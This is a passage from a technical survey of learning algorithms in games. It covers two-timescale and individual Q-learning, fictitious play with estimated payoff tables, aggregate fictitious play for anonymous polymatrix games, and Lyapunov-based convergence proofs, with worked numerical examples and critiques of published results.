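where β_i(π_{-i}) is player i's smoothed best response to the others' current strategies. These are the smoothed best-response dynamics. Each player's strategy heads straight for its current smoothed best response, which moves as the other players adjust. The equation assumes that all players use the same λ_k.

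In the running example, with softmax at τ = 0.5, the rest point is p ≈ 0.449 and q ≈ 0.380, while both are 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium. Solutions near the rest point spiral inwards, completing a turn in about 2.6 units of slow time, and their distance from it shrinks by a factor of e in each unit. With λ_k = 1/k, a million plays give about five turns.

Leslie and Collins proved that, for any finite game and any number of players, every value Q_k(a) approaches the expected reward of a against the others' current strategies with probability one. They also proved that, with probability one, the strategies form an asymptotic pseudotrajectory of the smoothed best-response dynamics. Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch had earlier connected these dynamics to smooth fictitious play, in which players see every action, know their own reward functions, and give a smoothed best response to the observed frequencies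 of the others' actions. Any proof that smooth fictitious play converges with probability one, if based on the global behaviour of these dynamics, therefore also applies to the payoff-based algorithm. Such a proof exists for two-player zero-sum games, where the dynamics have a Lyapunov function.

The two-timescale algorithm differs from smooth fictitious play in what converges. Its strategies follow the equation directly, whereas in smooth fictitious play the observed frequencies follow it and players compute their strategies from those frequencies.

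In any game, if a run converges to values Q and strategies π, then π is a Nash distribution. The step sizes have an infinite sum, so a nonzero average update at the limit would move the iterates away from it. Both average updates must therefore be zero there, which gives Q(a) = r(a, π_{-i}) and π = β(Q), the conditions for a Nash distribution. The result does not cover runs that fail to converge, such as those that cycle and keep returning to points that are not Nash distributions.

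Later work has kept this pair of updates. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) calls them doubly smoothed best-response dynamics and studies how many plays they need. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) reviews payoff-based rules for zero-sum Markov games, where the players' actions also change the state of the environment.

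### Individual Q-learning: one recursion instead of two

In 2005 Leslie and Collins published a simpler algorithm, individual Q-learning, which has no strategy recursion. Each player computes its strategy directly from its current values, π_k = β(Q_k), and updates the value of the chosen action by

Q_{k+1}(a_k) = Q_k(a_k) + (μ_k/π_k(a_k)) [R_k − Q_k(a_k)].

There is only one timescale. The new feature is the division by the probability of the chosen action, an idea that Leslie credits to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. The player updates a with probability π(a), but the step is larger by the factor 1/π(a), so the two cancel. With π_{-i} now standing for the strategies that the other players compute from their own values, the limiting equation is

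Q'(a) = r(a, π_{-i}) − Q(a).

The division makes all values adjust at the same average rate. Without it, the values of rarely chosen actions would adjust more slowly than those of frequently chosen ones, and the player would be slow to find out if a rarely chosen action had become profitable.

Equal rates also connect the values to fictitious play. Consider a two-player game and let m be a running average of player 2's actions, updated with the step μ_k. Player 1 never sees m, but it is useful in the proof. It follows m' = π_2 − m, where π_2 is player 2's current strategy. Player 1's expected reward is linear in player 2's strategy, so

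d/dt r_1(a, m) = r_1(a, π_2) − r_1(a, m).

Subtracting this from the equation for Q_1(a) cancels the term r_1(a, π_2), so the gap D = Q_1(a) − r_1(a, m) satisfies D' = −D and decays like e^{−t}. Player 1's values therefore approach those it would compute if it had recorded player 2's actions and knew the payoffs. If each action's value adjusted at its own rate, the terms would not cancel.

The values thus estimate rewards against the opponent's average past play, whereas the two-timescale algorithm estimates rewards against current strategies. The two estimates agree once play settles. But in games with more than two players, the argument from averages can fail. Suppose player 1 earns 1 only if players 2 and 3 both choose H, and those two alternate between long periods of both choosing H and equally long periods of both choosing T. Each chooses H half the time, so if they chose independently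 with these frequencies, player 1 would earn 1/4 on average, but the actual average is 1/2.

Polymatrix games avoid this difficulty because each reward is a sum over pairs of players. Leslie and Collins had proved that the strategies in individual Q-learning converge to a Nash distribution in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players receive the same reward. Donmez and Sayin (2024), in *Generalized Individual Q-learning for Polymatrix Games with Partial Observations*, used the pairwise structure to extend the convergence result to any number of players in two classes of polymatrix game. In one, all players' rewards add up to zero. In the other, a single potential function gives the change in any player's reward when that player alone switches action. They proved that the weighted averages of past actions converge with probability one to the set of Nash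 distributions.

### The price of dividing by a small probability

Player 1 again starts with both values at 0, τ = 0.5 and μ_k = 0.3. Under individual Q-learning, it must play H with probability 0.5, so the step after a reward of 1.6 from H is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the value of H rises to 0.96. This one lucky reward raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.87 at the next play. In the two-timescale example, the same reward first changed the probability one play later, by about 0.02.

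The effect is larger for rare actions. If an action has probability 0.01 and μ_k = 0.05, the step is 5. A reward one unit above the estimate then raises the estimate by five units, which puts it four units above the reward. Values updated with steps above 1 are no longer weighted averages of rewards, so the usual argument that they stay bounded fails.

Even steps below 1 can be noisy. If the strategies are held fixed and a single reward has variance σ², the estimate has variance of about μ_k σ²/(2π(a)) when μ_k/π(a) is small. Without the division by π(a), the variance would be about μ_k σ²/2 for every action, because the player would average over the same number of recent rewards for each one, although a rare action's rewards would go further back in time. The division therefore removes the extra lag of rare actions but makes their estimates noisier. For an action with probability 0.01, the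 standard deviation is ten times as large as it would be without the division.

Leslie considered reducing the step to keep the values bounded, but saw no trouble in simulations and left boundedness as an assumption. Donmez and Sayin instead use the step

min{1, μ_k/π_k(a)}.

When the limit of 1 applies, the player replaces its old estimate with the latest reward. With this limit, estimates that start within the range of the rewards stay there, so the probability of every action stays above some fixed minimum. Once μ_k falls below this minimum, the limit never applies again. Until then, rare actions still adjust more slowly than the others.

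How long this takes depends on the temperature. In the running example without outside noise, the lower limit is 0.0025 at τ = 0.5, so with μ_k = 1/k the step can reach 1 only during roughly the first 400 plays. At τ = 0.1 the same bound rules out such steps only after about ten trillion plays. This is a worst case, and play may settle much sooner, but convergence with probability one does not rule out a long erratic start.

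These guarantees also assume that all players follow the same rule with the same step sizes, as *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) points out. This is a strong assumption in payoff-based learning, where a player may not know who else is learning or how. That paper studies players who differ in how often they can see the opponent's action.

### Rewards that go straight into the strategy

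A player can also learn without action values. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) starts from a score update equivalent to individual Q-learning, then derives a rule that updates the mixed strategy directly from observed payoffs. One advantage is that the player doesn't need a formula for turning scores into probabilities. Such a formula is hard to obtain for smoothing terms other than entropy.

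An older rule of this kind, due to Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, shows what can go wrong. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After choosing a_k and receiving R_k, the player moves its strategy a fraction λ_k R_k of the way towards always choosing a_k. A high reward reinforces the action strongly and a low reward weakly, but no reward ever counts against it. The average movement is

π'(a) = π(a) [r(a, π_{-i}) − r(π)],

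where r(π) is the player's expected reward from its whole strategy. This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which actions that do better than average become more common.

Its right-hand side is zero at every pure profile, including those that are not equilibria, and Leslie and Collins warn that the algorithm can converge to one of these. The only randomness comes from the player's own choice of action, so as the strategy becomes pure, the randomness fades and the player stops testing the alternatives.

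This can happen even to a single player with no opponents. Suppose that one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.9, that the player initially chooses the better one with probability 0.1, and that λ is constant at 0.1. Each choice of the worse action multiplies the probability of the better one by 0.95. The chance that the player never chooses the better action is the product of 1 − 0.1 · 0.95^n over n = 0, 1, 2, …, which is about 13 per cent. This can still happen with shrinking steps such as k^(−0.8), because the probability of the better action falls fast enough for the corresponding product to stay positive.

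Leslie analysed the rule in matching pennies, where player 1 earns a point if two coins match and player 2 earns it if they differ. If the players choose heads with probabilities p and q, the quantity h = p(1 − p)q(1 − q) is largest at the mixed equilibrium, p = q = 1/2, and zero when either player is pure. Its expected value after a play is exactly

(1 − λ_k²) h.

With constant step sizes, h tends to zero, so play approaches the edge of the strategy space even though the game's only equilibrium is in the middle. If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the expected value of h stays positive and the strategies can keep circling, as they did in Leslie's simulations.

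Leslie then had each player estimate its own average reward on a faster timescale and divide its strategy step by that estimate, so that a player who is doing badly adjusts more. All 100 simulated runs of matching pennies ended close to the mixed equilibrium, although progress was slow. Leslie could not rule out that the modified rule sometimes ends at a pure profile that is not an equilibrium.

### When the noise never fades

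Two papers from 2025 study regularised learning, in which each player adds up its payoffs over time and chooses a smoothed best response to the totals. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, consider finite games in continuous time. At every moment, player i receives a noisy payoff for each of its actions, including those it does not choose, and its totals Y_i follow

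Y_i' = v_i + noise.

Here v_i lists the expected rewards of player i's actions against the others' current strategies. The noise does not weaken over time, and it affects the payoffs in every direction. If the smoothing term is entropy and there is no noise, the strategies follow the replicator equation.

Under mild conditions on the smoothing term, Cauvin and colleagues proved that in any game, and at any level of noise, every player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy in finite expected time. If the strategies converge, the limit must be a pure Nash equilibrium. A profile is stable if play that starts nearby is very likely to stay nearby and converge to it. This holds exactly when the profile is a strict equilibrium, meaning that any player who deviates from it does worse. The running example has no pure equilibrium, so this kind of learning cannot converge there. Without noise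 the strategies would circle the mixed equilibrium, but with noise they drift outwards on average and leave any region away from the edges in finite expected time. They do not settle at an edge either, since no pure profile or other face of the strategy space is stable.

This is consistent with the warning about pure profiles that are not equilibria. Cauvin and colleagues' players keep receiving payoffs for actions they have almost stopped choosing, so they find out when another action is better. A payoff-based player following the Börgers-Sarin rule does not get this information.

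The drift comes from adding payoffs instead of averaging them. Suppose two actions have the same mean reward and a player observes both rewards at each of 10,000 plays, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 141, and a softmax at temperature 1 turns a difference of that size into an almost pure strategy. Averaging the rewards reduces that standard deviation to about 0.014, which keeps the softmax very close to an even mix.

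Averaging does not by itself ensure convergence. Leslie and Collins point out that fast value estimates can work with any of the standard dynamics based on expected rewards. If players used accurate values to follow the replicator equation, their strategies would still circle in the running example. Under the two-timescale algorithm, the strategies spiral inwards there because the slow equation moves each one towards a smoothed best response.

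*Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies games with continuous actions, where each player follows noisy estimates of the slope of its own payoff. It distinguishes two classes of games by how the paths from two different starting points behave when all players follow the exact slopes without constraints. In strongly monotone games, the distance between the paths shrinks at a fixed exponential rate or faster. In null-monotone games, such as the zero-sum game with payoffs x_1x_2 and −x_1x_2, the distance stays constant.

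With a constant step size λ, the expected value of a measure of distance from equilibrium grows without limit in null-monotone games with unbounded action sets. In strongly monotone games, the players reach the neighbourhood of the equilibrium in finite expected time but keep fluctuating around it. There is a radius R, proportional to √λ, such that in the long run they spend at least a share 1 − R²/r² of their plays within any distance r > R of the equilibrium, provided that this neighbourhood lies inside the action sets. Within distance 2R, for example, the share is at least three quarters.

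Shrinking steps are known to produce convergence in strongly monotone games. Lotidis and colleagues note that in null-monotone games the expected distance still grows without limit if the steps shrink so slowly that their squares have an infinite sum. Leslie's formula for matching pennies has the same threshold because, for steps λ_k between 0 and 1, the product of the factors 1 − λ_k² is zero exactly when the squared steps have an infinite sum. Steps that shrink faster stop the noise from driving play outwards, but they don't create an inward pull, which null-monotone games lack.

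## Estimating payoffs when the other players' actions are visible

A player who can see the others' actions can keep a separate reward estimate for each joint action a. The mean reward r_i(a) that it is estimating stays the same when the others change their strategies. The player still has to track how the others behave, using a second set of numbers called its beliefs.

### Fictitious play with a table of values

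In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced around 1950, player i keeps an estimate π̂_j of each opponent's strategy. After every stage it moves the estimate towards the action a_j that the opponent has just played:

π̂_j ← π̂_j + λ_k [e(a_j) − π̂_j],

where e(a_j) is the strategy that always plays a_j. With steps of one over the number of plays so far, π̂_j is exactly the frequency of each past action. The player then chooses a best response, as if the others randomised independently with these frequencies.

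Brown's players know their payoffs. A player who does not can add a table with one value for each joint action. When joint action a occurs for the n-th time and brings a reward R_i, the player updates that entry alone:

Q_i(a) ← Q_i(a) + μ_n [R_i − Q_i(a)].

To value its own action a_i, it averages the table over its beliefs:

Σ_{a_{-i}} Q_i(a_i, a_{-i}) · Π_{j≠i} π̂_j(a_j).

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier proposed learners of this kind in 1998 but, as Chapman and colleagues point out, gave no conditions for convergence. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) extends the combination of beliefs and estimated values to games whose state changes.

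Suppose again that in the running example player 2 plays H for 2,000 plays and then switches to T for good. Player 1's entries for the joint actions HH and TH stay correct after the switch, and it only has to learn the entries for HT and TT. If its beliefs are past frequencies, it still prefers T only once the frequency of H falls below 2/5, which takes 3,000 more plays, as many as the reward-averaging player needed. Player 1 now averages over the opponent's past in its beliefs instead of its values, so it can update its beliefs faster without making its payoff estimates noisier.

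### What the two speeds still do

In the payoff-based algorithm, the fast variable follows expected rewards that shift with the strategies. Here the fast equation for one entry is

Q_i'(a) = p(a) [r_i(a) − Q_i(a)],

where p(a) is the share of plays in which joint action a occurs. Beliefs affect p(a), and therefore how fast the entry converges, but not the value to which it converges. The rest point is a constant, so the tracking error has no lag and consists only of noise and the remains of the initial guess.

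Updating the payoff table and the beliefs at different speeds still lets a proof treat the table as correct while analyzing the beliefs, but this separation is unnecessary if every joint action keeps recurring. Each entry then averages independent noise around a fixed mean, so it converges with probability one under the Robbins-Monro conditions alone. As the entries converge, the error in the players' best responses tends to zero. Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that fictitious play still converges despite such errors in the main classes of games where it converges without them. If the players also explore at a constant rate, a theorem on differential inclusions by Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Sylvain Sorin applies instead.

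Separation can even make the payoff estimates less accurate. For a fixed mean, the natural choice is the plain average, which uses steps of μ_n = 1/n. After 10,000 visits to an entry, its error is about 0.01 times the standard deviation of a single reward, compared with about 0.045 times for steps of n^(−0.6).

A player who estimates the expected value of an action directly again needs two speeds. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *A Computationally Efficient Implementation of Fictitious Play for Large-Scale Games*, study players who know their payoffs but cannot feasibly sum over all joint actions, because the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of players. At each stage they draw one joint action at random from their beliefs, look up what each of their own actions would have earned against it, and average the results with step μ_k. The beliefs change by an amount of order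 1/k per stage, so the expected values being estimated change too. Swenson and colleagues therefore require 1/(kμ_k) → 0, which is the usual condition λ_k/μ_k → 0 with λ_k = 1/k, together with a finite sum of squared steps. Under these conditions the frequencies of play converge to the set of Nash equilibria in potential games, in two-player zero-sum games and in generic two-player games where one player has only two actions.

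Sampled fictitious play, an older method, draws a new batch of samples at each stage k and then discards it. The batch size has to grow faster than √k. In a simulation with 1,000 drivers and 50 parallel routes, Swenson and colleagues found that this method and their own improved at similar rates per stage. At stage 10,000, the older method's schedule requires 251 samples, while their method requires one.

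### Counting actions instead of players

If each of N players has n actions, a table with one entry per joint action has n^N entries. With three actions per player, each player's table has 243 entries in a five-player game and about 3.5 billion in a 20-player game. Every entry needs repeated visits, so large tables are slow to learn even when there is enough memory to store them.

Kara and Başar shrink the table by assuming that the game is anonymous. In an anonymous game all players have the same actions, and a player's reward depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who chooses which. Traffic is an example, because a driver's delay depends on how many cars take the same road. Player i can then replace the others' joint action with a count vector x, whose entry x(b) is the number of other players who chose b. There are C(N+n−2, n−1) such vectors, so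 the table needs

n · C(N+n−2, n−1)

entries. For three actions this gives 45 entries with five players and 630 with 20.

In aggregate fictitious play, player i also replaces its separate beliefs about the others with a single belief m_i about the count vector:

m_i ← m_i + λ_k [e(x) − m_i].

An aggregate belief contains different information from separate beliefs about each opponent. If two opponents alternate between both playing H and both playing T, as in the earlier three-player example, the aggregate belief correctly assigns probability zero to one playing H and the other playing T, while separate beliefs assign it probability 1/2.

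In a polymatrix game the difference has no effect on expected rewards. Each reward is a sum of pairwise rewards r_ij(a_i, a_j), and anonymity implies that shuffling the opponents leaves the sum unchanged. Averaging over all shuffles gives

r_i(a_i, x) = Σ_b x(b) w_i(a_i, b),

where w_i(a_i, b) is the average of r_ij(a_i, b) over the opponents j. The reward is linear in the counts, so its expectation depends only on the mean count of each action. Under the aggregate belief, the mean count of b is a weighted average of past counts. Under separate beliefs, it is the sum over opponents of the weighted frequency with which each has played b. The weights are the same, so the two numbers are equal. If the players know their payoffs and break ties in the same way, ordinary and aggregate fictitious play therefore produce exactly the same actions.

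The same formula allows a smaller table than the one Kara and Başar use. A player who knew that the game was polymatrix would need only the n² numbers w_i(a_i, b), which means nine numbers for three actions, regardless of how many players there are. The player would have to fit them by regression, because each reward combines several of them.

For anonymous games that are not polymatrix, it remains open whether aggregate fictitious play converges whenever ordinary fictitious play does. In a related method, joint-strategy fictitious play, players respond to the frequencies of joint actions. Swenson and colleagues stress that this fundamentally changes the dynamics, although with some inertia the method reaches pure equilibria in potential games.

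### The algorithm with unknown payoffs

At each stage of two-timescale aggregate fictitious play, the players do the following:

1. They play their chosen actions. Each player sees the others' counts x and its own noisy reward R_i.
2. Player i moves the entry Q_i(a_i, x) towards R_i, with a step μ_n that depends on how often that entry has occurred.
3. Player i updates its belief m_i with the smaller step λ_k, where k is the stage.
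4. With probability δ, all players explore together, each drawing its next action uniformly. Otherwise, each player chooses the action that maximises Σ_x m_i(x) Q_i(a_i, x).

Exploring together requires a common random signal, which is a demanding assumption for players who otherwise act separately. Kara and Başar expect the result to extend to independent exploration without much difficulty. That may be true of the limit, but convergence could be much slower. With four players, three actions each and δ = 0.1, shared exploration reaches any given joint action once in 810 plays on average. If each player explored independently with the same probability, all four would explore at once and reach that joint action only once in 810,000 plays on average.

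### Entries that change at different times

Only one entry of each player's table changes at a stage. Perkins and Leslie (2012), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, prove the theorem that Kara and Başar cite for recursions of this kind. Each component has its own counter and takes its step size from that counter instead of from the stage number. The limiting equation x' = F(x) becomes the differential inclusion

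x' ∈ {D F(x) : D is diagonal with entries between c and 1},

for some c > 0. Each component moves in its usual direction, but its speed may vary over time as long as it stays above c. The recursion converges to a set if that set is the global attractor whatever the value of c. The table passes this test easily, since each entry approaches its own mean at any positive speed.

Basing each entry's step size on its own visit count, rather than on the stage number, speeds up the estimation of rare entries. Suppose the step size is n^(−0.6) and an entry occurs in 1 per cent of plays. Its visit count is a hundredth of the stage number, so its step is about 16 times larger than that of an entry updated at every stage. Its estimate therefore adjusts at about 16 per cent of the speed of the other entry's, compared with 1 per cent if both step sizes were based on the stage number. With step size 1/n,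 the larger step would fully compensate for the rarity.

The theorem also requires that the steps never increase, so that a rarely updated entry never takes a smaller step than a frequently updated one. In addition, for every η between 0 and 1, the ratio μ_⌊ηk⌋/μ_k must stay below some bound A_η. Otherwise the steps of rarely updated entries could become so large relative to the others that frequently updated entries would hardly move in comparison. Powers such as k^(−0.6) meet both conditions, but a sequence whose drops keep getting sharper does not. If every component changes in at least a share η of the stages, the speed limit c = η/A_η suffices.

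Earlier theorems assumed that all components would change at comparable rates, which nobody can check before a run. Perkins and Leslie derive this property from the components' probabilities of changing. They also allow the drift to be a set, so their result covers exact best responses, which Borkar's Lipschitz condition excludes. When two actions tie, the set contains every mixture of them, and the limiting path may move towards any of these mixtures.

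### The convergence theorem and its proof

Kara and Başar consider an anonymous polymatrix game with random payoffs, and the δ-greedy best-response dynamics

π_i' = (1 − δ) b_i(π_{-i}) + δ/n − π_i,

where b_i(π_{-i}) is an exact best response under the expected payoffs and δ/n stands for the uniform strategy weighted by δ. If the set of ε-Nash equilibria attracts the solutions of these dynamics, then under the algorithm the frequencies of the players' actions converge to that set. The assumption holds for zero-sum polymatrix games and potential games if δ is small enough for the chosen ε.

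The proof begins with the table. With the beliefs frozen, every entry approaches its expected reward. Now insert the correct table into the slow recursions, and let f_i be the weighted frequencies of player i's own actions, updated with the same step λ_k as the beliefs. In the limit,

m_i' = (1 − δ) e(x*) + δu − m_i,

f_i' = (1 − δ) e(a_i*) + δ/n − f_i,

where a_i* is player i's best response to its belief, x* is the count vector of the others' best responses, and u is the distribution of counts when everyone explores. Because payoffs are linear in the counts, a best response to m_i is also a best response to the frequencies f_{-i}. The equation for f_i is therefore the δ-greedy best-response equation, and the assumption about its attractor completes the argument.

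One step needs repair because Kara and Başar's algorithm violates a condition that Perkins and Leslie require, that the update probabilities be Lipschitz continuous in the current values. The condition holds in Perkins and Leslie's own example, a single learner in a changing environment, because the learner draws its actions from a slowly moving strategy mixed with some exploration. In Kara and Başar's algorithm, the players choose exact best responses most of the time, so the probability of visiting an entry jumps whenever a best response changes.

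The theorem still holds because the payoffs that the table estimates are fixed. Shared exploration gives every joint action a probability of at least δ/n^N at every stage, whatever the players believe. Each entry is therefore updated infinitely often and converges as an ordinary average does. The frequencies are updated at every stage, so their analysis needs no asynchronous theorem, and they follow the best-response dynamics with a vanishing error. This argument does not use the condition λ_k/μ_k → 0 either.

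### Uniform actions do not give uniform counts

Kara and Başar's equations for the beliefs treat u as uniform over all count vectors. Their algorithm draws uniform actions, which makes the counts multinomial. With three opponents and three actions, there are ten count vectors:

| Opponents' choices | Number of count vectors | Probability of each if counts are uniform | Probability of each if actions are uniform |
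|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 3 | 1/10 | 1/27 |
| Two the same, one different | 6 | 1/10 | 1/9 |
| All three different | 1 | 1/10 | 2/9 |

This error does not affect the theorem. The counts always sum to N − 1, and by symmetry every action has the same mean count, so the mean is (N − 1)/n under either distribution, which is 1 in the table. Since payoffs are linear in the counts, the amount exploration adds to each action's expected payoff is the same under both distributions. The best responses and the equation for f_i are therefore unchanged, and only the limiting belief m_i differs.

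This argument requires linearity. If a player earned 1 only when all three opponents chose rock, the expected payoff would be 1/10 under the uniform distribution and 1/27 under the multinomial.

The correct distribution also implies that the smaller table fills more slowly, because aggregation doesn't speed up visits to the rarest entries. An entry where all the opponents choose the same action corresponds to a single joint action. With δ = 0.1, exploration reaches it once in 810 plays, no more often than in the full table. An entry where the three opponents all choose different actions combines six joint actions, so exploration reaches it once in 135 plays.

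### The rock-paper-scissors simulation

Kara and Başar tested the algorithm on the noisy rock-paper-scissors game described earlier, with four players. The outside noise took the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, a standard deviation of about 2.2. They used δ = 0.1, table steps (k+1)^(−0.6) and belief steps (k+1)^(−0.7). In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action a third of the time.

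They compared aggregate fictitious play with two-timescale fictitious play on the full table, using the same parameters, and with individual Q-learning at temperature 0.1, using the same step sizes for the values. All three algorithms received the same outside noise. Under aggregate fictitious play, player 1's action frequencies each came close to one third. The distance of all players' frequencies from equilibrium fell faster and more smoothly than under either alternative. The total error in its payoff table also fell faster than with the full table.

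Each table's error is a sum over all its entries, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The full table has 81 entries per player and the smaller one has 30. Every value in both tables starts at zero, which gives initial errors of 90 and 42 per player, so the smaller table has a lower error before learning begins. The distance from equilibrium is a fairer measure.

Even by that measure, the comparison with individual Q-learning is weak evidence about the value of counting actions. Individual Q-learning ignores the other players' actions, and it divides its steps by probabilities that can become extremely small at a temperature of 0.1 with rewards between −7 and 7. The comparison with the full table isolates the effect of aggregation better, but it covers only one small game.

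### Exploration that fades

With a constant δ, the players never stop making random choices. Chapman and colleagues let exploration fade, and they want the actions themselves to reach equilibrium, not just their frequencies. Their players also keep a value for each joint action, but explore independently. If each of N players chooses every action with probability at least c·k^(−1/N) at stage k, then every joint action has probability at least c^N/k. The sum of these lower bounds is infinite, so every joint action is played infinitely often and all estimates converge with probability one. This requirement becomes severe as N grows, because exploration must fade more slowly. With ten players, the minimum exploration rate after a million plays is still about a quarter of its initial value.

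Players combine the table of estimated payoffs with one of three rules for choosing actions. In adaptive play, a player remembers the last m stages, samples s of them and plays a best response to the sample. In better replies with inertia, a player repeats their last action with some fixed probability and otherwise picks an action that would do better against the play they remember. In regret matching, a player switches to another action with a probability proportional to how much more they would have earned, on average, by using that action every time they chose their current one.

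The guarantees assume generic games, in which no player is indifferent between two of its actions. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint action, the players can reach a pure equilibrium by switching to best replies one player at a time. Let L be the maximum length of the shortest such sequence of replies over all starting joint actions.

| Rule | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive play, with s ≤ m/(L + 2) | Weakly acyclic | The probability that play is at a Nash equilibrium tends to 1 |
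| Better replies with inertia | Weakly acyclic when any improving reply is allowed | The same |
| Regret matching | All generic games | The frequencies of joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria |

A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions under which no player would gain by always replacing one of its actions with another. The results for adaptive play and better replies cover generic potential games but not the running example, which has no pure equilibrium. Regret matching does apply to that example.

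The proofs need no slow recursion. In a generic finite game, after a finite but random number of plays, all estimates are accurate enough to give the same best and better replies as the true payoffs. From then on, adaptive play and better replies behave exactly as if the players had known their payoffs from the start. In regret matching, small errors in the switching probabilities remain, but they vanish as the estimates converge.

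For the two rules with finite memory, Chapman and colleagues also need the starting point's effect on play to die out. With N players and a memory of m stages, a run of m exploratory stages can replace any memory with any other. If exploration fades like k^(−1/(mN)), such a run has a probability of order 1/k, which is just enough for these runs to keep occurring. Exploration fades very slowly at this rate. With three players and a memory of eight stages, it halves only when the number of plays grows by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million.

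The test game for these rules had three players, two actions each and two pure equilibria, one giving every player a payoff of 5 and the other a payoff of 2. The noise was uniform between −ē and ē, with ē drawn between 5 and 10 for each of 50 scenarios, and each scenario had 50 runs. After 800 plays, actual play was at an equilibrium in 83 per cent of runs for adaptive play, 86 per cent for better replies and 83 per cent for regret matching. Without the exploratory choices, the figures would have been above 96 per cent for the first two rules and 90 per cent for regret matching. Adaptive players with a memory of eight were each still exploring about 9.5 per cent of the time, which accounts for the gap.

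Chapman and colleagues deliberately broke the conditions by using a softmax rule whose temperature fell as 16 · 0.9^k. By play 100 the temperature is below 0.0005 and exploration has practically ended. Play then settled, with about 96 per cent of runs at an equilibrium for better-reply players and about 92 per cent for fictitious-play learners with a joint-action table. Neither figure improved noticeably by play 2,500, because the remaining runs were stuck with wrong estimates. Learners who estimated values only for their own actions settled within 100 plays, with fewer than 60 per cent of runs at an equilibrium.

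This supports the condition that every joint action must recur, although the loss was small for better replies. The evidence for the stricter, memory-dependent condition is weaker, because better replies did almost as well with exploration k^(−1/N)/8, which violates that condition, as with the slower schedule. Under the same faster schedule, learners who valued only their own actions also reached an equilibrium in about 97 per cent of runs, but they needed 10,000 plays.

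Chapman and colleagues also reduce the exploration needed in sparse games, where a player's reward depends only on its own action and those of a few neighbours. The table then needs to cover only those actions. With 20 players on a ring, three actions each and rewards that depend on the two adjacent players, it has 27 entries instead of 3.5 billion. Exploration can also fade faster, like k^(−1/3) instead of k^(−1/20), and the estimates still converge.

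## Which games the slow dynamics solve, and which make them cycle

Under the payoff-based algorithm, strategies follow the smoothed best-response dynamics

π_i' = β_i(π_{-i}) − π_i,

so the algorithm can be relied on to converge only where these dynamics do. Proofs of convergence therefore need a Lyapunov function for this equation. Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins found one for two-player zero-sum games and another for two-player partnership games.

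### Zero-sum games

Write β_i for player i's smoothed best response to the others' current strategies. By switching to it, player i would gain

G_i = [r_i(β_i, π_{-i}) + τ v_i(β_i)] − [r_i(π) + τ v_i(π_i)],

counting the smoothing term as part of the reward. This gain is never negative, and it is zero only if player i already plays β_i. The regularised Nash gap V is the sum of these gains, so it is zero exactly at a Nash distribution.

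In a two-player zero-sum game, r_1(π) and r_2(π) cancel, which leaves

V = r_1(β_1, π_2) + r_2(π_1, β_2) + τ Σ_i [v_i(β_i) − v_i(π_i)].

To see that V decreases, take player 1's best smoothed reward, r_1(β_1, π_2) + τ v_1(β_1). Since β_1 maximises it, a small change in β_1 has no first-order effect, and only the movement of π_2 matters. That movement is β_2 − π_2, and rewards are linear in π_2, so player 1's best smoothed reward changes at the rate r_1(β_1, β_2) − r_1(β_1, π_2). Player 2's changes at the rate r_2(β_1, β_2) − r_2(π_1, β_2). The two rewards at (β_1, β_2) cancel because the game is zero-sum. Finally, v_i is concave, so as π_i moves towards β_i, v_i(π_i) rises at a rate of at least v_i(β_i) − v_i(π_i). Adding everything up gives

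V' ≤ −r_1(β_1, π_2) − r_2(π_1, β_2) − τ Σ_i [v_i(β_i) − v_i(π_i)] = −V.

The gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^{−t} in slow time, at any temperature. Proofs of convergence rates use the same function. Leslie also shows that V is strictly convex in a zero-sum game, so there is only one Nash distribution. An earlier convexity proof by Hofbauer and Hopkins did not use the zero-sum condition, so, as Leslie points out, it would have implied that every game has a single Nash distribution. This is false for simple coordination games.

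### Common rewards and potentials

If all players receive the same reward r, the function

U(π) = r(π) + τ Σ_i v_i(π_i)

increases along solutions, so −U is a Lyapunov function. With the other strategies fixed, U is strictly concave in π_i and β_i maximises it. Each player therefore moves straight towards the maximum of a concave function, which raises U at a rate of at least G_i. This works for any number of players. If the game has finitely or countably many Nash distributions, the strategies converge to one of them, though not necessarily the one with the highest reward.

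In a potential game, the potential can replace r in U, because it gives every player the same best responses as the player's own reward.

### Exact best responses

With τ = 0, V becomes the ordinary Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe how Christopher Harris used a Lyapunov function in 1998 to prove that exact best-response dynamics converge in two-player zero-sum games. Without the smoothing terms, the calculation above gives V' = −V at almost all times. In continuous-time fictitious play, beliefs are averages over the elapsed time t, so slow time equals log t and the gap falls like 1/t. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) credits this rate to Harris.

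The argument extends to zero-sum polymatrix games with any number of players. Let b_i be player i's exact best response. Player i's reward is a sum over opponents, so r_i(b_i, π_{-i}) changes at the rate r_i(b) − r_i(b_i, π_{-i}) even when all the opponents move at once. Summed over players, the r_i(b) terms add up to zero, so again V' = −V. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves that fictitious play converges in these games by treating it as a perturbed version of dynamics with a Lyapunov function. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) defines a similar gap for each state of a two-player zero-sum Markov game.

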